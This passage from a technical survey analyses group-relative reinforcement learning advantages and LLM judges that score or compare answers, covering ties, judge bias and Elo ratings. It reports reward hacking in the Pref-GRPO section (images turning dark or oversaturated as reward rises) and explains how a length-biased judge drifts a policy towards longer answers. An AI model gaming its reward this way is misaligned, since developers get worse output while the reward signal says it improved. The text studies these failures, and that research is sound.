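| 4 | 1.00 and −1.00 | 1.14 and −1.14 |
| 7 | 0.38 and −2.65 | 0.29 and −2.00 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Within any one group, the order of pass-or-fail rewards therefore gives the same information as their size, because two values have only one gap between them. The methods differ only in how much weight they give to each group. With average ranks, the advantage is always 2G/(G − 1) times the reward minus the group's average reward. GRPO would compute the same advantage, up to a factor that is the same for every group, if it did not divide by the standard deviation.

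Breaking the ties at random would give the three passes 2, 1.43 and 0.86, and the five failures 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2. The average for the passes and the average for the failures are the same as with average ranks, but one failed answer now has a positive advantage. About 29% of the average squared advantage comes from the arbitrary order within the passes and within the failures.

A second reward can replace this arbitrary order with an informative one, as the process reward model's scores do in G3PO. Pronesti and colleagues tested the method on maths and also on judging whether clinical trials have flaws that could bias their results. Average accuracy on the clinical trial task was 59.5%, compared with 57.7% for GRPO on correctness alone. On medical exam questions, G3PO scored 65.2% and GRPO 62.7%. However, a learned score almost never produces exact ties, so two answers whose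 scores differ only in the third decimal place still get different ranks.

### Near ties and illusory advantage

When rewards in a group are nearly tied, dividing by their standard deviation turns tiny differences into full-size advantages. For example, rewards of 0.801, 0.800, 0.800 and 0.799 have a standard deviation of 0.0007, which gives advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7 would give the same advantages, although the gaps are a hundred times as large. Average ranks give 2, 0, 0 and −2 in both cases. Four equal rewards have no effect.

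Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking, in which a policy earns higher rewards without doing better work. They trained a text-to-image model using reward models that score one image at a time, and similar images got nearly identical scores. With one reward model, UnifiedReward, the scores rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed after about 160 steps. HPSv2's scores were also more tightly clustered, which fits the explanation, but two reward models are too few to establish a pattern.

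They overstate the effect in their mathematical argument. They write the update as 1/σ times a sum of reward gaps, where σ is the group's standard deviation, and conclude that the update grows as σ shrinks. But the gaps in the sum shrink along with σ. GRPO's average squared advantage is 1 however close together the rewards are, unless they are all equal. A near tie therefore causes an update of ordinary size, based on differences that may be meaningless.

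Choi and colleagues treat the same amplification as a benefit of GOPO. Other methods favour prompts whose rewards vary widely, while they intend GOPO to amplify "small but reliable" differences. The two papers disagree mainly about whether small differences in a reward model's scores are reliable.

### Comparing real differences with judge noise

How well scores separate nearly tied outputs depends on how much the outputs differ in true quality compared with the noise in the scores. Suppose the true quality of the outputs in a group and the noise in the judge's scores are both normally distributed. The table shows how much of the variance in scores then comes from true quality, and how often the scores rank two randomly chosen outputs correctly.

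| Spread of true quality, relative to noise | Share of variance that is real | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 99% | 97% |
| 3 times as large | 90% | 90% |
| Equal | 50% | 75% |
| A third as large | 10% | 60% |
| Zero | 0% | 50% |

In the first two rows, GOPO's approach makes sense, even if the scores differ only in the third decimal place. A program that measures the running time of code, for example, might reliably detect such differences. In the last two rows, GRPO and GOPO mostly amplify noise. A difference must also be large enough to matter, since reliably saving a thousandth of a second may not deserve as much influence on training as fixing a bug.

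A developer can measure the noise by asking the judge to score the same answers several times. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *ArenaRL* for one group of answers from an agent trained on open-ended tasks. They report that scores bunch between 0.8 and 0.9 as the agent improves, and that the noise was about as large as the spread between different answers. The real differences may be even smaller than this suggests, because the spread of single scores already includes the noise. If the two were equal, noise would account for the whole spread.

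Repeated scoring detects only errors that change from one attempt to the next, so a judge that always adds half a point to long answers will look consistent.

One remedy is to multiply each advantage by the share of reward variance that comes from true differences in quality. If the standard deviation of true quality is a third of that of the noise, this share is a tenth, and an advantage of 1.41 becomes 0.14. A cruder method is to increase the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. With a constant of 0.01, the most extreme advantages would be only about ±0.09 for the rewards near 0.800, but still ±1.24 for those spread from 0.7 to 0.9.

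### Pref-GRPO's win rates

Wang and colleagues instead replaced scores with direct comparisons. Their method, Pref-GRPO, generates a group of images for each prompt, and a preference model picks the better image in every pair. An image's reward is its win rate within the group. Comparing every pair takes 28 comparisons for eight images and 120 for 16.

GRPO's usual formula then turns the win rates into advantages, so Pref-GRPO doesn't remove the amplification. If the comparisons rank four nearly identical images consistently, those images get the same advantages as four images of very different quality, from 1.34 for the best to −1.34 for the worst. Pref-GRPO can help only if comparisons give a more accurate order than scores, or if the sizes of the scores were misleading.

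Researchers ran an experiment to separate these two possibilities. In one version, they kept UnifiedReward's scores but used them only to decide which image won each pair.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates derived from those scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the preference model | 69.5 | 70.5 |

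UniGenBench and GenEval both measure how well images match their prompts. Converting scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained over UnifiedReward scores on UniGenBench, and 0.9 of the 3.3 points on GenEval. The rest came from using a different model that compares images directly. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that switching to relative rewards is the key to stable training, because converting even the old scores to win rates greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. They may be right, since the drift concerns stability rather than benchmark scores. But near ties still produce full-sized advantages with win rates, so the result is stronger evidence that the sizes of the scores cause the drift than that the amplification of near ties does.

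The extra comparisons took little time. With groups of 8, calculating rewards took 7 seconds per training step using comparisons and 3 seconds using scores. With groups of 16, it took 22 seconds and 5 seconds. Comparisons in the larger groups required 7.5 times as many requests to the reward model as scores did, but the server could process many of them in parallel.

### Tournaments

Comparing every pair takes more computation for agents that plan trips or write research reports, because the judge may have to read two long records of searches, reasoning and results. ArenaRL therefore ranks the answers in a tournament. The judge sees two answers together and scores each one, then scores them again in reverse order, and the program adds up each answer's scores.

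Zhang and colleagues tested five formats on travel planning, with 8 answers per group. The win rates measure how often the trained agent's plans beat a fixed set of plans from strong commercial models.

| Format | Comparisons for 8 answers | Comparisons for 16 answers | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer against one reference answer | 7 | 15 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 32 | 28.3% |
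| Double elimination | 14 | 30 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 30 | 32.5% |
| Every pair | 28 | 120 | 32.9% |

The Swiss system pairs answers that have similar records so far. Double elimination removes an answer after two losses.

The researchers chose seeded single elimination. The policy first produces a reference answer by always choosing the most likely next token, and the judge compares the other seven answers with it. These scores set the seeding, so that the strongest answers don't meet in the first round. The top seed plays the bottom seed, the second plays the second from bottom, and so on, with winners advancing. An answer's rank depends on how far it gets, and average scores break ties between answers that lose in the same round. As with Pref-GRPO, the program standardizes the ranks, so the advantages always have the same overall size.

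The win rates were measured on 250 test tasks, so each has a standard error of roughly 3 points. Every format clearly improved on the starting model's 16.4%, but the differences between formats could be largely due to chance. The main argument for seeded elimination is that it seems to do about as well as comparing every pair while using half as many comparisons, or a quarter as many for groups of 16.

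In the main test, ArenaRL's win rate on travel planning was 41.8%, while GRPO's was 16.4%, no better than that of the model it started from. But ArenaRL's judge had access to the agent's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge scored only the final answers, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from comparing outputs.

*ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on a related method, reports a cleaner test. Its versions of GRPO and Pref-GRPO started from the same fine-tuned model, used the same judge and considered only final answers. Comparing every pair of answers raised the win rate from 16.4% to 32.2% on travel planning, and from 25.2% to 47.3% on research tasks. This is strong evidence that comparisons helped, although the final evaluation also used comparisons, and one of its two judges was the model that had supplied the training rewards.

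The ArenaFlow paper also compares costs, for groups of 16 answers to 8 prompts:

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens | Training time | Win rate on travel planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 million | 57 minutes | 16.4% |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 million | 122 minutes | 32.2% |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 million | 76 minutes | 35.9% |
| ArenaFlow | 248 | 1.97 million | 82 minutes | 55.4% |

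These figures count one call per pair, so judging each pair in both orders would double ArenaRL's calls. Its win-rate advantage over Pref-GRPO is hard to interpret because ArenaRL ran without the initial fine-tuning here and its judge received more than the final answers.

ArenaFlow uses the same tournament as ArenaRL but gets more information from each comparison. The judge picks a winner and identifies the steps that helped it win. The update gives those steps more weight, especially if they helped to win a late round. The judge also describes useful strategies, which the agent can look up in later tasks. The win rate fell from 55.4% to 48.6% without the extra weight on important steps, and to 41.2% without the stored strategies. Much of ArenaFlow's improvement therefore comes from the judge's explanations, not just its preferences.

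### Forcing a choice between equal outputs

Win rates and tournaments produce winners even when all the outputs are equally good. If an unbiased judge compares eight equally good answers, each verdict is like a coin toss, and some answers will win more often than others by luck. Standardizing the win rates turns these chance differences into advantages about as large as those that real differences in quality would produce.

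The noise would be smaller without the standardizing step. If the advantage is 4 times the win rate minus 2, as in GOPO, a consistent ranking of eight answers gives an average squared advantage of 1.71. If each comparison is a coin toss, wins and losses partly cancel, and the average falls to 0.57. For a group of G answers, the coin-toss average is 3/(G + 1) of the average for a consistent ranking, which is a third for groups of 8 and 18% for groups of 16. Comparing every pair can therefore reveal when a judge sees no real difference, but Pref-GRPO discards this information by dividing by the standard deviation. A single ranking from an elimination tournament doesn't contain it.

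If the judge is unbiased, the noise averages out over many groups, though it slows training and can move the policy at random. Wang and colleagues tested something similar by reversing 10% of the verdicts during training. Pref-GRPO's score on UniGenBench fell only from 69.5 to 67.9, well above the 63.6 from training on scores. But random reversals don't favour any particular kind of image, so the test doesn't show how a biased judge would affect training.

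Suppose four of the eight equally good answers are long and four are short, and the judge picks the long one in 60% of mixed pairs. Long answers then have an expected win rate of 55.7%, and short ones 44.3%. After standardizing, a long answer gets an average advantage of about 0.3, with random variation of about 1 around it. The bias is hard to notice in a single group, but over 100 groups it adds up to about 30, while the random variation adds up to about 10. Over 10,000 groups, the totals are about 3,000 and 100. The policy therefore drifts towards longer answers, although they are no better.

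Judging each pair in both orders, as ArenaRL does, cancels a preference for whichever answer comes first. If answers are instead presented in random order, that preference only adds noise. Reversing the order can't remove a preference for length, confident wording or dark images, because such a preference favors the same answer in either order.

Finely graded pointwise scores have the same weakness, because a small bonus for length decides the order of answers whenever their real differences in quality are smaller than the bonus. A coarse scale offers some protection. If a judge gives all eight answers in a group a 4 out of 5, their advantages are zero and a slight preference for length has no effect.

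Comparisons can have the same protection if the judge can declare a tie and each tie counts as half a win. Eight equal answers would then all have a win rate of 50% and an advantage of zero. But in ArenaRL's formula for comparing every pair, an answer earns a win only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss for both. An answer that ties with all seven others would have a win rate of zero, the same as one that loses to all seven.

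## LLM judges that score and LLM judges that compare

A scoring judge sees the prompt and one answer and returns a number. A comparing judge sees the prompt and two answers and returns "A", "B" or, if the instructions allow it, "tie". A program turns scores into a choice by picking the answer with the higher score, and it has to pick at random if the scores are equal.

A comparison prompt can tell an LLM judge to avoid ties, but a scoring prompt can't, because the judge sees only one answer at a time. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used both kinds of prompt with GPT-5. The comparison prompt told the judge to choose a winner unless the two answers were truly indistinguishable. The scoring prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100, based on helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness.

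### Good overall correlation, poor choices

Landesberg's main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Three answers came from one Llama model with 70 billion parameters and the fourth from a larger Llama model, so most were similar in quality. A released set of reference scores from 0 to 1 served as the ground truth.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers. Much of this agreement came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. A judge can do well on this measure by scoring answers about tax law, which are usually worse, below answers about the sky, without identifying the best answer about tax law. When Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from its scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

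Landesberg measured the practical effect using recovery, which is the share of the possible gain over random choice that a judge achieves. Suppose four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice averages 0.74. If the judge gives the first two the same top score, choosing between them at random averages 0.80, which recovers about 37% of the possible gain. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5 recovered only 21.0%. It picked the best answer for 31.6% of prompts, compared with about 25% for guessing.

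GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on the scale from 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When GPT-5 gave two answers different scores, it put them in the right order 68% of the time.

### Comparing the answers directly

Landesberg then tested both protocols on the same 7,000 pairs.

| Measure | Scoring | Comparing |
|---|---|---|
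| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when the judge picked a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Correct, with each tie counted as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 gave both items the same score although their reference scores differed. When it compared the items directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs, and 78.5% of its choices were right. Its accuracy rose from 66% for small reference gaps to 94% for large ones. GPT-5 could therefore detect many differences that its scores did not reflect.

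The recovery figures in the table equal twice the tie-adjusted accuracy minus 100%, so they seem to give every pair the same weight, however large the difference in quality. The pairs include 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful. If both protocols got all of those right, recovery on the other pairs would be roughly 15% for scoring and 58% for comparing, which is still a large advantage for comparing.

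The evidence is weaker for choosing among four answers. On 3,741 prompts, ranking the answers by their share of wins raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost none of these prompts had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six on smaller samples, comparing did worse:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery when scoring | Recovery when comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
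| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are too small to be conclusive. Scaling the main test's margin of error to these sample sizes gives about 16 points for 100 prompts and 25 for 40. GPT-5's 79.8% from scoring is also too far from the 21.0% in the main test for the two results to be directly comparable.

### Why a finer scale may not help

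GPT-5's ties seem to come from giving most answers to the same prompt one of very few values, rather than from using only about 20 values overall. In a simulation that held the noise in the judge's opinions constant, recovery was 57.6% on a continuous scale, 54.9% with 20 levels and 40.8% with 5, so a judge that uses 20 levels well loses less than 3 points. Landesberg tried rounding the scores to 20 levels and found that recovery stayed the same, but this is weak evidence because GPT-5 was already using about 20.

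Some judges score much better than others. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery from scores ranged from 18.6% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69.4% for GPT-5.2, and their within-prompt correlations were 0.23 and 0.70, respectively. A developer who gets poor results from scoring might therefore fix the problem by using a better judge.

Rescaling the scores doesn't help, because an increasing function leaves both the order and the ties unchanged. Landesberg also tried a correction that used each answer's length. It broke ties and raised recovery by 2.6 points on average across five judges, but it lowered the share of untied pairs ranked correctly by 3.7 points.

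Ties are also common in other kinds of scoring. *GenArena* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on pairs of edited images with known human preferences. The model's scores tied in 23.5% of pairs and favoured the image humans liked less in another 18.2%.

Comparing texts doesn't always remove ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), judges compared texts by their relevance to a search query and declared ties in about 24% to 45% of pairs. One judge, Gemma, was right in 50% of pairs, wrong in 6% and undecided in 44%, so it was right in 89% of the pairs it decided.

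### How style affects the two protocols

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found that LLM judges are more sensitive to features that should not matter when they compare answers than when they score them. They wrote questions with three formatting instructions that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs. Both answers in each pair followed all three instructions, but they rewrote one answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only the formatting instructions, so the correct verdict was always a tie.

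Four open-weight judges, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave both answers the same score on a scale from 1 to 7 in 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the answers directly, they chose a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, even though the prompt offered that option.

In another experiment, the researchers took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversations for testing chatbots. They rewrote the answer that the judge had ranked lower, keeping its facts the same, and checked whether the verdict changed. On average, this reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts from scores. The gap was similar for all four judges. Unlike in the formatting experiment, a reversal here is not necessarily a mistake, because tone and clarity can be part of an answer's quality.

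Tripathi and colleagues tested whether scores change little with style only because they are too coarse to reflect small differences of any kind. They made the assertive answer break one, two or three of the formatting instructions. The comparing judges became much worse at choosing the answer that followed the instructions, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two. The scoring judges' accuracy hardly changed, so their scores could reflect a broken instruction without being swayed by the assertive tone.

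Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *The Comparative Trap* that whether scoring or comparing works better depends on the answers being judged. They used 1,131 human verdicts on ordinary answers from MT-Bench and 319 misleading pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction. The table shows how often each judge agreed with people.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing | Misleading pairs, scoring | Misleading pairs, comparing |
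|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 51.6% | 60.7% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.7% | 67.2% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 54.6% | 67.9% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 52.3% | 69.4% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

For the misleading pairs, the researchers averaged over the judge's possible scores, which almost never produces a tie. Scoring still did better than comparing, so judging an answer on its own seems to help even when the scores are fine-grained. The advantage was smallest for GPT-4o, at about six pairs out of 319.

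The judges gave whole-number scores for the ordinary pairs, so ties may explain part of their poor results. But when Jeong and colleagues averaged over the possible scores on a different set of 358 ordinary chat pairs, comparing still did better than scoring (93.9% to 90.2% for GPT-4o).

The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong comparisons of misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse answer but gave the flaw too little weight and chose that answer anyway.

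### Repeating the same comparison

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two LLM judges repeat the same evaluations 50 times on 29 tasks, each with two strong answers. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a task differed from its most common verdict. These differences were concentrated in a minority of tasks. The median rate was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 28% of tasks had a rate above 20%.

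The same judges also scored each answer 50 times. The average scores of the two answers typically differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that a judge comparing two answers can pick a winner even when they differ little or not at all in quality.

A small gap between average scores can still be real. Repeated scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the difference between two averages of 50 scores has a standard error of only 0.12. Single scores would have been less consistent than the comparisons. If the true gap were 0.36, the better answer would get the higher score only about two thirds of the time, before rounding to whole numbers. The experiment therefore shows that a single comparison of close answers is unreliable, but not that scoring each answer once would be more reliable.

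The sample is small, and both judges are older, inexpensive OpenAI models. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between repetitions, so position rather than randomness may have caused some of the changes. Setting the judges' sampling temperature to zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, reduced the average rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict also reduces the effect of random changes, but not of a consistent bias. On average, 11 repetitions were enough to match the majority verdict of all 50 repetitions with 95% probability.

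### Telling a correct tie from a missed difference

The experiments by Landesberg and by Tripathi and colleagues seem to support opposite conclusions about ties because they used different kinds of pairs. Most of Landesberg's pairs differed in quality according to the reference scores, so most ties were mistakes. Tripathi and colleagues' formatting experiment paired answers that were equally good by design, so a tie was always correct.

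Landesberg's data contain both kinds of error. The judge's scores tied in about 4,190 of the 7,000 pairs. The reference scores differed in 3,662 of these and also tied in the other 520 or so. When comparing, the judge declared only about 270 ties in total, so it must have picked a winner in at least about 250 of the pairs where both sets of scores tied.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, developed a way to measure these errors separately. They studied judges that favour answers with citations, using pairs of three kinds:

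- In equivalent pairs, the answers had the same content, but one also displayed citations.
- In borderline pairs, one answer was slightly more specific. At least one of two human annotators chose a tie in 96 of 100 cases.
- In pairs with a moderate difference, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out part of the evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 cases.

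In one moderate pair, both answers correctly said that descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. One gave all the evidence connecting the Black Seminoles to that place, while the other left out part of it.

With a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 86% of comparisons between equivalent answers. Stricter prompts removed this bias, but some also made judges miss real differences. The table shows how often each judge declared a tie under three of the five prompts.

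| Judge | Type of pair | Plain prompt | Correctness first | Strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Borderline | 32.2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Moderate difference | 0% | 1.0% | 98.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Borderline | 51.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moderate difference | 0% | 28.5% | 89.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Borderline | 70.0% | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | Moderate difference | 0.5% | 21.0% | 85.0% |

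The "correctness first" prompt told judges to ignore citations but to separate equally correct answers by how complete their evidence was. GPT-5.5 behaved almost ideally under this prompt, declaring ties in nearly all the borderline pairs and almost none of the moderate ones. Claude and DeepSeek missed many moderate differences. The strictest prompt told judges to declare a tie whenever the final answers were equally correct, so the high tie rates under it mostly show that the judges followed instructions.

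Claude's and DeepSeek's ties on moderate pairs were also poor indicators of closeness. Under the "correctness first" prompt, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 pairs, and human annotators had chosen a tie on only about 5 of those. DeepSeek tied on 33, and annotators had chosen a tie on 5 of those. Since annotators chose ties on 9 of the 100 pairs, a judge that declared ties at random would have matched them almost as often.

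A developer can't detect this problem from the overall tie rate. If half the pairs in a test set contain equally good answers, a perfect judge would declare a tie on 50% of the pairs, and so would a judge that decided each tie by tossing a coin. The test set needs separate groups of pairs that people have judged equal and unequal. The unequal group should include moderate differences, because the judges in this study still recognized plainly wrong answers at least 93% of the time.

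### Averaging over the judge's possible scores

Before an LLM judge outputs a score, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Normally the program keeps only the most likely one. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) recommends using the probability-weighted average instead. In its example, the most likely score for each of two answers is 5 out of 5, so they tie. Their averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first answer wins.

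The average was more accurate than the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 test conditions, which covered both scoring and comparing. The table shows RewardBench results for scoring on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most likely score | 84.0% | 72.2% |
| Accuracy with the average score | 88.0% | 79.3% |
| Pairs in which the most likely scores tied | 17% | 35% |
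| Accuracy of the average on those pairs | 72% | 69% |

Breaking ties accounts for almost all the improvement. The benchmark counts a tie as half right, so getting 72% of GPT-4o's tied pairs right adds 22 points on those pairs. They make up 17% of all pairs, so this adds 3.7 points overall, out of a total gain of 4.0. The same calculation for Llama gives 6.7 of 7.1 points.

A finer scale did not have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues extended the scale to 99, the most likely scores still tied in 20% of pairs for GPT-4o and 24% for Llama.

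Averaging the scores assumes the steps between them are equal. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that uses only the order of the scores. It calculates the probability that a score drawn for the first answer is higher than one drawn for the second, and subtracts the probability that it is lower. Accuracy was 87.8% for GPT-4o and 78.9% for Llama, almost the same as with averages. The benefit therefore seems to come from using the probabilities rather than from treating the scores as cardinal.

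Asking the judge for a short explanation before the score can make averaging its possible scores less effective. The score then follows from the one line of reasoning the judge has written, so the possible scores vary less. For GPT-4o, their standard deviation fell from about 10% of the scale to 4%. Accuracy with the average score fell slightly for GPT-4o, from 88.0% to 87.4%, and more for Llama, from 79.3% to 72.7%.

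A developer who can't see the probabilities can sample several scores and average them. Landesberg did this with five scores per answer on 500 prompts. The share of prompts with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring each answer once and then rescoring only the top two when they were close gave 51.0% accuracy, with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

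Probabilities can also show how sure a comparing judge is, but they may be badly exaggerated. Landesberg examined 490 comparisons. When the output-token probabilities gave answer A an average 98% chance of being better, A was better only 61% of the time. When the judge instead stated its probabilities, which averaged 88%, A was better 76% of the time. Even an accurate probability would measure certainty, not preference strength.

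### Separate analysis before comparison

Jeong and colleagues propose PRePair, a method intended to combine the advantages of the two protocols. The judge first analyses each answer without seeing the other, then reads both analyses and picks the better answer.

One test prompt called for an example of artificial intelligence. The better answer described a robot vacuum cleaner, while the worse one listed many applications. GPT-3.5 Turbo praised the list for its breadth when it analysed both answers together, but when it analysed the list alone, it pointed out that the prompt called for a single example.

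| Judge | Misleading pairs, ordinary comparison | Misleading pairs, PRePair | Ordinary pairs, ordinary comparison | Ordinary pairs, PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

PRePair greatly helped the weaker judges on misleading pairs but made almost no difference to GPT-4o. With PRePair, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 did about 3 points worse on ordinary pairs. For GPT-4 and GPT-4o, scoring was still slightly better on the misleading pairs.

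A control experiment supports the idea that hiding the other answer matters. The judge again wrote a separate analysis of each answer, but this time it could see both answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo got 37.6% of misleading pairs right and GPT-4o-mini got 68.7%, hardly better than with ordinary comparison.

PRePair needs extra calls to the judge to analyze each answer, but a program can save and reuse the results, so ranking eight answers adds only eight analyses to the usual 28 comparisons.

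Zhao and colleagues tested a related method, TRACE. In one call, the judge turns both answers into records that list the conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning steps and missing evidence, but leave out the citations. In a second call, it compares the records. The three commercial judges then chose the more complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons where completeness differed moderately. When two complete answers differed only in how they displayed citations, the judges declared a tie in 93% to 100% of comparisons.

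TRACE cost five to six times as much as a single comparison. Its first call also does part of the judging, because it has to identify any missing evidence. The results therefore don't show how much the second call contributes.

Training can combine scoring and comparison without adding model calls when the judge is used. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains a judge on scores and on comparisons built from the same examples. Like IRPM's judge, it scores one answer at a time.

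### Combining verdicts from both orders

When developers run each comparison in both orders to offset position bias, the two verdicts may disagree. They can then record a tie, but this discards the judge's confidence in each verdict. For example, if the judge gives answer A a 90% chance of being better in one order and a 40% chance in the other, the verdicts conflict, but the average probability is 65% in favour of A.

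Wang and colleagues compared these approaches using Llama-3.1-8B, which judged many pairs inconsistently. Combining the probabilities before choosing a verdict raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1% on RewardBench and from 57.5% to 78.1% on MT-Bench.

Always turning the combined probabilities into a definite verdict makes a 51% preference look the same as a 99% one. On RewardBench, the average squared error rose from 0.240 to 0.265, although accuracy improved. Keeping the combined result as a number reduced the error to 0.222.

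Even with both orders combined, the better protocol depended on the judge. GPT-4o got 90.5% of RewardBench pairs right by comparing and 88.0% by scoring, while Llama-3.1-8B got 74.2% by comparing and 79.3% by scoring. Jeong and colleagues also found that on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, this Llama model did 12.6 points better by scoring, while all four GPT models did better by comparing.

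## What average scores, win rates and ratings say about a model

Suppose a judge scores models X and Y from 1 to 10 on ten prompts. Y gets a 7 on every prompt, while X gets an 8 on six of them and a 3 on the other four. X gives the better answer 60% of the time, but its average score is 6 and Y's is 7.

| Measure | X | Y | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 60% | 40% | Which model gives the better answer more often? |
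| Average score | 6.0 | 7.0 | Which model gives better answers on average, if every point is worth the same? |
| Answers scoring below 5 | 40% | 0% | How often does the model give a poor answer? |

Someone who can discard a bad answer without harm might sensibly choose X, but a developer who has to deal with the consequences of each bad answer would probably choose Y.

Y's lead in the averages depends on the sizes of the steps between grades. X would come out ahead if the step from 7 to 8 were more than two thirds of the distance from 3 to 7. On an equal-step scale it is a quarter of that distance, so Y's lead is fairly safe. If X's weak answers scored 6 instead of 3, X would lead by 7.2 to 7, but that lead would hold only if the step from 7 to 8 were more than two thirds of the step from 6 to 7.

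Averages also depend on who does the grading. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, annotators' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 on a scale from 1 to 5. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. If different people rate different models, leniency alone could produce a gap of more than a point between the models' averages. Having everyone rate every model cancels out leniency, but annotators who favour extreme grades still have more influence on the gap.

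### Opponents and prompts

A model's win rate against a pool depends on which other models are in the pool. If the pool contains X, Y and a model W that scores 5 on every prompt, X beats W 60% of the time and Y always does, so Y has the higher average win rate, 70% to 60%. If W instead scores 7.5 on every prompt, X leads 60% to 20%, even though the answers from X and Y are the same. A Bradley-Terry rating fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair would rank the models in the same order as their average win rates, so the ratings of X and Y would also switch order.

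Win rates and ratings also depend on the mix of prompts. If the prompts X handles badly made up 55% of the total instead of 40%, X would win only 45% of its comparisons with Y. On a public site where users write the prompts, a rating measures performance on whatever they happened to ask.

No win rate or rating can show that a model is good enough. Subtracting 2 from every score in the example doesn't change X's 60% win rate, and adding 500 to every model's rating doesn't change any predicted result.

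Ratings are easier to interpret when the comparison includes a known competitor. In *Before the Action*, Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to propose hypotheses from incomplete evidence, and entered a reference answer derived from expert documents as an anonymous sixteenth competitor. Three models received higher ratings than the reference. People still have to decide whether matching the reference is good enough for their purpose.

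### How leaderboards calculate ratings

Elo, a rating system best known from chess, updates two models' ratings after every comparison. It first predicts A's chance of winning:

P(A wins) = 1 / [1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)]

After each comparison between models A and B, the Elo system adds K × (result − prediction) to A's rating and subtracts the same amount from B's. The result is 1 if A wins, ½ for a draw and 0 if A loses, and the prediction is A's expected result given the two ratings. If A has a rating of 1500, B has 1600 and K is 32, the prediction is 36%. A's rating rises by 20.5 points after a win or 4.5 after a draw, and falls by 11.5 after a loss. A steady win rate of 60% corresponds to a lead of 70 points.

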